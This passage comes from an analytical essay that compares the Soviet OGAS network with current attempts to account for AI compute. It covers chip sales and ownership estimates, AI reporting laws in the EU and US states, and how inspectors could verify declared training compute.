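Cost and rivalry are also hard to separate as reasons why OGAS was not built. The estimate rose from 5 to 40 billion roubles largely because the designers agreed to let ministries have their own centres. Someone who rejected OGAS as too expensive in 1980 would partly have been objecting to spending that was added to win the ministries' consent.

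Kuteinikov concludes that departmental interest was the main obstacle. In a 2025 article, Bodrova and colleagues find the same departmental approach across Soviet technology policy, along with too little investment and poor cooperation between military and civilian research, though they don't discuss OGAS. The evidence suggests that weak hardware is a good explanation for the delays of the 1960s, but that the ministries' interests better explain why the country later had thousands of systems and no network. The leadership could have overruled the ministries, but its decrees gave each one the responsibility, targets and money to build its own systems.

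### Trying to join the systems afterwards

In March 1971 a party congress decided that new systems should be compatible, so that engineers could later join them into OGAS. By then the ministries had already built hundreds of systems. Designing one took five to ten years, so many of those that opened in the 1970s must have followed plans made before the congress.

To combine their data, the ministries needed compatible records as well as connected computers. Suppose one ministry recorded sheet steel in tons under a code for its thickness, and another recorded it in square metres under a code for its use. A computer could transmit both records but could not add them until someone wrote a table translating one set of codes into the other. The government had planned 28 systems for whole branches of industry by 1970. Translating directly between every pair of them would take 28 × 27 / 2 = 378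 tables, while a common code would need only 28. But every ministry would then have to change or translate its own records, and most of the benefit would go to others. Conyngham cites a 1973 Soviet newspaper article about the search for a "common language" for the machines.

In a test in December 1978, engineers exchanged data between computers in five cities, Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk, which showed that long-distance links were possible. By 1985 the country had built 21 of the 200 shared centres, serving a little over 2,000 enterprises. According to the CIA study, relatively few factory computers had a direct connection to a ministry or regional network, and many of those that did used expensive dedicated lines. Most links ran up and down the hierarchy. Fewer than a tenth of enterprises had a management system, and factories used most of these systems only for accounting.

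The computers didn't reduce the paperwork either. Gerovitch puts it at roughly 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. The two figures are probably based on different ways of counting documents, so the exact increase is doubtful. Some growth is plausible, since each separate system produces its own forms and a factory that answers to several offices has to fill in all of them.

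OGAS ended with the economic reforms of the late 1980s. A 1987 law let enterprises plan more of their own production, which removed much of the need for a central plan. Personal computers had also made the large shared centres look outdated, and the government could not afford another redesign.

### What differs when the parties are rival companies

Soviet ministries all answered to the Council of Ministers, which could order them to use a common code, yet their systems were still incompatible. AI developers have no common superior. A government can impose reporting rules on companies under its jurisdiction, but an American developer and a Chinese one would follow the same rules only if their governments agreed on them or both companies had their own reasons to comply. A joint account of AI compute would require far less from its members than OGAS, however, so the lack of a common superior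 does not necessarily make it less likely to be built. Glushkov wanted to manage a whole economy through one network, whereas an accountant of AI chips might need only the number, type, location and owner of the chips on a given date.

Chips are also easier to describe than Soviet steel. A few manufacturers make most of them, so "H100" means the same thing in every company's records. Companies are more likely to differ in how they measure use. One developer might record the hours for which it reserved a chip, and another the hours the chip was working. If both reserve 10,000 chips for 100 hours and keep them busy 60 percent of the time, the first reports 1 million chip-hours and the second 600,000. Agreeing on a definition before companies build their reporting software would take much less work than converting years of records later. Companies could keep their internal systems and convert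 only the few figures they have to report.

The Soviet explanations based on secrecy apply less well to AI developers. A ministry that hid a factory's capacity from Gosplan was deceiving the state that owned the factory, whereas a private company may lawfully keep its customers, contracts and training methods secret. It also has good reasons to protect the details of its security, and competition law may forbid rivals from telling one another about their future capacity. A developer's refusal to open its databases is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide. Reporting to an independent office would be safer, because the office could publish totals without revealing each company's figures.

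Choosing that office could become as contentious as it was in Moscow. The Statistical Administration and Gosplan each designed a network that would have strengthened its own position, and the other agencies trusted neither. Cloud companies that own chips and also develop AI models would have a similar conflict of interest if they ran the account, because they would see their competitors' figures. Glushkov's group had proposed a new committee with no ministry behind it. This would have avoided the conflict of interest, but it left no powerful agency with a reason to fight for the plan.

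## A balance for AI compute: chips made, sold, owned and used

Researchers outside the AI companies have already pieced together a rough account of the world's AI chips. During 2026 the research group Epoch AI published estimates of the parts that go into the chips, the chips sold, the companies that own them and the developers that use them. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) and the related datasets rely on company accounts, press reports, analysts' estimates and research on individual data centres. Together they fill in most of a compute balance, a sources-and-uses table for AI chips:

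chips made = chips sold + makers' unsold stock

chips sold = chips running + chips awaiting installation + chips retired

chips running = chips used by the leading developers + chips used by everyone else

Unlike Gosplan's forecasts, this balance describes chips that already exist, so if its two sides don't match, at least one estimate or definition must be wrong.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

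Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e, based on how many 8-bit operations (simple calculations on low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second. A chip's weight is this number divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 has a weight of about 2.3 and Amazon's Trainium2 about 0.66, so 100,000 of each come to about 296,000 H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead.

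This weight leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and how much of its peak speed a chip reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and its H200 has 141, but each counts as one H100e. A large model may need several H100s to fit in memory, and slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for data from one another.

The choice of unit can even change which of two fleets is larger. Suppose one company has 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in their usual servers, and another has 300,000 Trainium2 chips. With the specifications and power estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its sales data, the two invented fleets compare as follows:

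| | 100,000 B200s | 300,000 Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 253,000 H100e | 197,000 H100e |
| Power, including servers | 209 megawatts | 261 megawatts |
| Fast memory | 19 million gigabytes | 29 million gigabytes |

The first company has 28 percent more H100e, but the second has 25 percent more power and 50 percent more memory.

Growth rates depend on the unit too. Using a new index of how well chips run finished models, Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built the index because improvements in running models can be much larger than arithmetic speed suggests. If an account also published the number of chips of each type,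 readers could apply different weights for different purposes.

### Estimating sales

Nvidia does not publish how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. It divides Nvidia's AI hardware revenue among chip types with the help of executives' remarks, then divides each type's revenue by its estimated price. For example, if Nvidia earned $25 billion from a chip priced at $25,000, it sold a million of them.

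In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that provide a check on this method. Excluding sales to China, Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by about 2 percent because the model's overestimate for Hopper partly offsets its underestimate for Blackwell. The difference grows to about 8 percent in H100e because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, which gives the underestimate more weight.

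Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" because it counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. An accountant who copied that number would have overcounted by 3 million chips, or about 7.6 million H100e. Companies still have to agree on what counts as one chip, even though chip models have clear names.

The estimate for Trainium2 was further off. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at 2.5 million chips. It based this mostly on the roughly one million chips running at two large Amazon data centres, scaling up by guessing what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch adopted Amazon's figure and left the old one on record, which made the mistake easy to trace. The overestimate of 1.1 million chips, equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, was large relative to Amazon's total but small relative to the world's.

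The sales data also omit AI chips made by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, though these probably provide less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The data, which start in 2022, may overcount the chips in use, because they never remove those that have failed or gone out of service. Chips probably last between three and six years, so some from 2022 may already be out of use. This matters little while new chips vastly outnumber old ones, but the balance will eventually need a figure for retired chips.

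Subject to these gaps, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower figure in January 2026, probably in large part because the Nvidia data available then ran only to October.

Two of the group's headlines give different growth rates, but both can be true because they measure different things over different periods. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson measures the total stock, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You measures the chips sold each quarter, which have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, which still raises the stock's average growth since 2022.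 If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. Another 2.5-fold increase in sales would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of some 53 million, so the figures for the end of 2025 are already well out of date as a guide to size.

### Installation delays

A chip enters the sales data when its maker records the revenue, usually on delivery to the first buyer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The chip may then spend weeks or months in a server factory, in transit or in an unfinished data centre before anyone uses it.

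If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were running. The delay matters so much because the stock is growing so fast. One quarter's delay reduces the running stock by 20 percent, compared with about 2 percent in an industry growing by 10 percent a year.

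The evidence on installation delays is thin. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But many of Nvidia's first GB200 servers stood idle for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated. Epoch AI argues that long delays across the industry would eventually reduce sales, since customers would stop buying chips they could not install. This seems right over several years, but in the short run a customer who fears a shortage has a reason to buy early and store the chips, much as Soviet factories hoarded steel.

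Using one delay for every chip also introduces an error. Suppose two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start immediately. If total sales reached 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 20 million by the end of 2025, about 11 million would be running at the end of 2025. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

### The leading developers' share

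Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The ranges have a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure, if the researchers' assumptions are right:

| Developer | Median, millions of H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
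| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The group's documentation puts SpaceXAI at 0.64 million, with a range of 0.59 to 0.79. The difference hardly affects the total, but it shows how easily even one organisation can end up with two figures for the same quantity.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which completes the balance:

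| Millions of H100e, end of 2025 | One-quarter delay | Two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 | 20 |
| Awaiting installation | 4 | 8 |
| Running | 16 | 12 |
| Used by the five developers | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Used by everyone else | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Five developers' share of running chips | 38% | 51% |

The share in the last column is probably too high because the total is calculated with a delay of two quarters, while the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta use a delay of only about one. Those two estimates start from the chips their parent companies own. With a two-quarter delay, fewer of those chips would be running, and the two labs' figures would fall to roughly 1.26 and 0.84 million H100e. The five developers would then have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent of the total.

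Adding medians is also only approximate. Most of these ranges stretch further above the median than below it, so the median of the true total is probably slightly higher than 6.1 million. Adding all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of 4.3 to 8.8 million, which is too wide unless the five estimates are all wrong in the same direction. They may be, to some extent, because they share assumptions about chips and delays.

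The line for everyone else is what remains after subtracting the other lines, so it includes all their errors. It must still include a lot of real work, which Epoch AI suggests comes from smaller developers of language models, companies running freely available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. The finding that leading developers used only around half of the world's AI chips, or less, holds with either delay. A rule covering only these five companies would therefore have missed a large part of the stock.

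The order of the five may have changed since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, more than it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

### Reaching one figure by two routes

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its computing capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100e by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling.

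Spending offers a second route. If a company pays $1.95 an hour for each H100e, a full year costs about $17,100. The researchers estimate that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, which would pay for about 209,000 H100e. They applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

| OpenAI, H100e | From power | From spending | Difference |
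|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 | 32% |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million | 6% |

The ranges overlap in both years, so the estimates do not contradict each other. Rounding explains only part of the gap in 2024, since 0.6 gigawatts could stand for anything between 0.55 and 0.65, an error of up to about 8 percent. The spending figure has a bigger weakness because it covers a whole year, and researchers have to guess how fast spending was rising to work out the rate in December, so they prefer the power figure.

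The close match in 2025 mainly supports the conversion rates. OpenAI published the power figures, so the match would be stronger evidence if the spending figures came from the cloud companies' records. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the power figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other electricity use at the sites, OpenAI has up to about 30 percent less computing power than estimated.

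Anthropic's figures disagree much more. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. As a rival, OpenAI would have had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity to its investors than to overstate it. If the estimate was too low, Anthropic's low spending is even harder to explain.

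Late growth and cheaper chips could explain the difference. Suppose Anthropic used 0.5 gigawatts for nine months and 1.4 for the last three, an average of about 0.73. If OpenAI grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, it averaged 1.25, so Anthropic's average use was 58 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic's bill would then be 42 percent of OpenAI's if it paid about 27 percent less per gigawatt. It did use many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. This timetable is invented and shows only that both figures could be right. Settling the matter would require Anthropic's monthly capacity and its contracts.

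A third piece of evidence supports the larger figure. Amazon built a data centre in Indiana for Anthropic that had about 470,000 H100e in Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic is probably also the main user of another in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, and it rents many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. A total of over a million H100e is therefore plausible, though this evidence is not entirely independent because the estimate of Anthropic's chip mix also relied on these sites.

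### Owners and users

Every line of the balance also depends on who is counted as having a chip. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. The owners dataset lists a rented chip under the cloud company, and the users dataset lists it under the developer. Either dataset can be used alone, but adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2.9 million H100e to the 20 million in the owners dataset would count nearly all of the two developers' chips twice.

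Rental chains make this harder. Microsoft rents some computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX starting in October 2026. If every company in such a chain reported all the capacity it controlled, the same chips could be counted three times. A usable rule would have each company report what it owns, what it rents from others and what it rents out. Accountants could then match each rental in both companies' reports and count each chip once, under its final user.

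Rentals also start and end, so each entry needs a date. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that had previously served SpaceX's own AI lab. Yet an Epoch AI table of the largest data centres over time lists Anthropic as the site's user for dates in 2024 and 2025, presumably because every row shows the current user. Anyone who took those rows as a record of past users would assign about 200,000 H100e to the wrong developer.

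Developers' models also run on computers that the developers don't control. Customers can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting in deciding whether to count the chips that serve these customers. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run its models, so its total excludes them, although they may have equaled as much as 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the corresponding chips, so they are included in its total and make up roughly 10 percent of it. As published, Anthropic's compute is 68 percent of OpenAI's. Excluding these chips for both companies gives about 61 percent, and including them for both gives about 55 percent if Microsoft's chips equaled the full 25 percent of OpenAI's fleet.

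The right rule for counting chips depends on the question, even if a strict accountant would want the same rule for both companies. The chips that run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's service indicate how widely people use those models, but OpenAI may not be able to switch those chips to training a new one.

### Labs inside larger companies

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest ranges because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide their chips. The estimate for DeepMind starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which about 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were running. Google said that about half its AI computing went to its cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models used 57 percent of the non-cloud half and 35 percent of the cloud half, since many business customers reach Gemini through the cloud. The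 average of the two shares is 46 percent, which gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e.

Google has confirmed only that its computing is split evenly between its cloud business and everything else. DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40 percent of Google's computing. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because training would then use most of the non-cloud half and leave little for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini.

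The main difficulty with Meta is deciding which of its computing counts as AI. Much of it goes to recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for users with models that resemble language models and run on similar chips. Epoch AI leaves these systems out and attributes about half of Meta's running chips to Meta's AI lab, a share it admits is rough. Including them would raise Meta's total from 1.00 million to about 1.81 million H100e, slightly above OpenAI's, and move Meta from fourth place to first.

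A company could exploit this by moving a project, on paper, from its AI lab to its advertising department. Counting all the AI chips in a corporate group would prevent that, but it would also count chips that run Instagram's recommendations the same way as chips used for a frontier model. An account could include both totals.

### Smuggled and unsold chips

The owners dataset's category for Chinese companies covers chips they bought through official channels. A separate estimate for smuggled chips appears only when a reader switches it on, which sensibly keeps an uncertain figure apart from firmer ones. A balance that includes this estimate should avoid counting these chips twice. Nvidia recorded a sale when it first sold each chip, so the world total already includes it under another buyer. Moving the chip to China should reduce that owner's figure by the same amount.

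According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of global AI computing power has arrived in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and American companies build data centres in many countries, so these shares don't show who owns or uses the chips. An account would need separate columns for location, owner and user.

Finally, the sales data leave out unsold chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had permission. These would add 0.7 million H100e to the total for chips made, more than SpaceXAI was using at the time.

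### Checking chips against their parts

Unsold chips still use factory capacity, so the supply of parts provides another check. Most AI chips combine a processor with stacks of fast memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins them in a process called advanced packaging. For each quarter, Epoch AI estimated how much processor silicon, packaging and memory went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and compared this with the world's supply.

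Suppose the four designers made 1.5 million chips in a quarter, each packaging wafer holds 16 chips, and 95 percent of the chips work. They would have used 1.5 million ÷ (16 × 0.95), or about 99,000 wafers. If the factories could process 110,000 wafers, the designers used 90 percent of that capacity, leaving a residual of 11,000 wafers. The real calculation also dates wafer use about eight weeks earlier, because factories package a chip well before its designer sells it.

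The four designers used an estimated 98 percent of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Memory became the tighter limit, and their share of it rose to 97 percent by the end of 2025. They used only about a tenth of the most advanced processor silicon in 2025, so the total amount of that silicon would be a poor measure of AI compute.

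This comparison comes close to the best Soviet double entry, because its two sides use largely different information. Chip numbers come mostly from the designers' revenue, while packaging supply comes from industry reports on factories. If estimated use had reached 120 percent of supply, at least one of the estimates would have been wrong. The 99 percent share offers only limited reassurance, because use exceeded supply in many of the simulations for that quarter, and a small change in the assumed delay would move chips into a neighbouring quarter. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals, where such errors largely cancel.

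The residual can be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for all but 36 percent of the world's fast memory, leaving a residual worth about $2.65 billion. American controls on selling this memory to China took effect that December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. At likely prices, those stacks cost between $1.3 and $1.7 billion, which would explain at least half of the residual. The residual fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. This timing makes stockpiling a good explanation, but the residual also includes unused capacity, other designers' chips and error.

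The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, allowed another check. When the United States restricted its export in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by the estimated cost of making one chip gives between 600,000 and 700,000 chips, which matches press reports. The match supports the cost estimate, unless the reporters did the same division. These chips had used scarce memory and packaging but never entered the sales data, so leaving them out would have created a false residual. They were so slow that together they came to only about 100,000 H100e, so H100e would be a poor measure of the factory capacity they used.

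### How much compute goes into final training runs

A developer's total compute covers research, training and serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI. Most of the research and development half goes to work other than training the models OpenAI releases. Developers also use chips to run small experiments, generate training data and train models they later abandon.

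Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public. Final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, had these shares:

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
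| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese totals come from the companies' own documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run. They divided the run's FLOP by the speed a chip reaches in practice and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on chips that reach a quarter of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, or $6.7 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without that model's training, the share would be about 12 percent, which is a lower limit because the research spending still includes work on the model.

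Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but their figures do suggest that OpenAI is not alone in spending a low share on final runs.

These are shares of spending, and final runs may account for a higher share of FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments, while developers plan final runs so that the chips stay busy. If final runs account for 10 percent of spending and use chips at 40 percent of peak speed, and everything else uses them at 20 percent, final runs perform about 18 percent of the FLOP.

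If OpenAI's 2024 share held in 2025, final training runs took only about 5 percent of its total compute spending. The number of chips a developer has is therefore weak evidence of how large a model it has trained. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. A chip count puts an upper limit on how much training a developer could have done, but finding out how close it came requires records of how the chips were used.

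## What AI developers must report, and how declared compute can be checked

AI companies keep detailed records of how they use their chips, but few laws require them to disclose these records. The European Union asks how much compute went into each model. In American state laws, compute helps determine which companies are covered, but the reporting requirements are mainly about safety. None of these rules requires enough information to fill in a compute balance.

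### What each law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to document the number of operations used to train each model, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act provides for a public list of these models, but regulators can keep the compute figures confidential.

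A company that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The energy figure is then not an independent check on the compute figure, because the two will agree even if both are wrong.

The threshold may also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of the most advanced models. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold to 10^26, as some researchers recommend, would offset less than two years of growth.

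California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The idea behind the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. These claims are about risks and safeguards, not the number of chips a company has.

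New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version defined a large developer by its compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment switched to revenue, which companies already record in their accounts. The state can therefore identify large developers without measuring compute, but it still needs to know whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

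The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement giving its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The statement need not cover chips, computing operations or electricity. The developer must send a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York's public-records law does not apply to the incident reports or the risk summaries. From 2028, a state office will publish yearly totals for incidents only.

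This office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office may be able to ask for more than the law lists, because a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". That wording seems to allow it to ask for a chip count, though a developer could object that the law is about safety. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance.

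A federal order of October 2023 was the closest the United States came to an account of chips. It required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. Reporting began in early 2024, and the government revoked the order in January 2025.

| | Compute figures reported | Who receives them | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
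| EU AI Act | Training operations, training time and energy, by model | AI Office, on request | List of models above the threshold |
| California SB 53 | None | – | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act | None listed in the law | – | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| Federal order, revoked 2025 | Large clusters and training runs | Federal government | Nothing routinely |

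### Why the returns do not add up

Only the EU's figures could be added up, and the sum would be misleading. The EU threshold uses cumulative compute, so a model's total includes the earlier training it builds on. New York likewise counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). Suppose a developer trains a base model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then makes two specialised versions, each using another 0.2 × 10^26. Each version has a total of 2.2 × 10^26. Adding them gives 4.4 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 2.4 × 10^26. Cumulative counting suits a threshold, which applies to one model at a time, but a total across models would need each run listed once, with its own date.

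The units are also ambiguous. The federal order covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, but it did not specify the precision of the numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit operations as at 16-bit ones, so the threshold could mean roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. New York's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" doesn't specify precision either.

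Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so even a perfect total of training compute would leave out most of the compute developers use. The EU, California and New York laws don't require developers to report how many chips they own or rent, how many are idle or waiting to be installed, or how much compute they use on experiments and abandoned models. The revoked federal order would have supplied some figures on capacity, and the EU's documents supply some on use, but no regulator has had both.

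Sharing reports between governments would help only a little. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The same platform could presumably carry compute figures if any state collected them, but the figures would still need checking. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on the compute figures developers report, and none has set up an independent technical way to test them.

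### Subtracting declared uses from what the chips could do

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check declared compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe it as a comparison between sources and uses of compute. Inspectors estimate how much work a site's chips did or could have done, subtract the operator's declared uses that they have verified, and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a training run that breaks the rules.

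Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s that were all active for 100 days, which makes 24 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors first check that this run really happened, for instance by repeating random segments of it on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They then work out how many chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

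At peak, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. Utilisation is the share of this peak that the run achieved, and the inspectors have to estimate it:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours left over | Training possible in the leftover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 23.8 million | 0.2 million | 2 × 10^23 operations |
| 40% | 20.8 million | 3.2 million | 5 × 10^24 operations |
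| 50% | 16.7 million | 7.3 million | 1.3 × 10^25 operations |

The chips and the declared run are the same in every row. If inspectors assume 35 percent utilisation, almost all the chip-hours are accounted for. If they assume 50 percent, the site could have trained a second model above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume a high figure, so that an unusually efficient operator can't hide spare chip time. But an honest operator that reached only 35 percent would then be unable to explain 7.3 million chip-hours. They suggest basing the figure on the best results that similar sites achieve in practice, and helping operators who fall short to improve. Utilisation of about 50 percent is common in training, but the range across all kinds of work is from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

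Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from electricity:

operations = energy used by the chips × operations per unit of energy

If the chips draw 10 megawatts for 100 days and perform 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, the total is 4.3 × 10^25 operations. A 10 percent error in the efficiency figure would change this by 4.3 × 10^24, nearly half the EU threshold. Efficiency depends on the type of calculation, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. While training Llama 3, Meta found that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

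A third approach uses patterns of power use and data traffic instead of counting operations. Training and other kinds of work produce characteristic patterns, so inspectors could record the pattern of a verified run and accept chip-hours that match it. Baker and colleagues think the approaches can be partly combined. For example, if an operator finds a way to run much more efficiently than the inspectors assumed, its power pattern may change too.

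### The run that took half as much work again

Even an honest declaration can differ from an accurate measurement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

The extra operations come from recomputation. In each training step, the chips first calculate the model's answer and then work backwards through the calculation to find how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the first calculation, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Training the model requires 10^25 distinct operations, but the chips perform more than that because they repeat some of them.

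Inspectors who measured 1.5 × 10^25 operations and subtracted the declared 10^25 would find a residual of 5 × 10^24. A third of the work would seem to be missing, although no second run took place. To compare like with like, they have to multiply the declared figure by the ratio of operations performed to operations required:

10^25 × 1.5 = 1.5 × 10^25

The residual is now zero. But the operator supplied the ratio, and a high enough ratio could account for almost any gap. Baker and colleagues therefore propose agreeing on a maximum in advance. The strictest maximum, 1, would ban recomputation but make training substantially less efficient. Re-running a segment of the declared code could also show how much recomputation it actually does. The problem mostly disappears when finished models answer requests, because this normally involves no recomputation.

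A gap's size, measured in operations, matters more than its percentage. A residual of 5 × 10^24 operations is half the EU threshold of 10^25, so it is too small to contain a run above that threshold. With a declared run of 10^26, the same 50 percent gap would be 5 × 10^25 operations, enough for five runs at the threshold.

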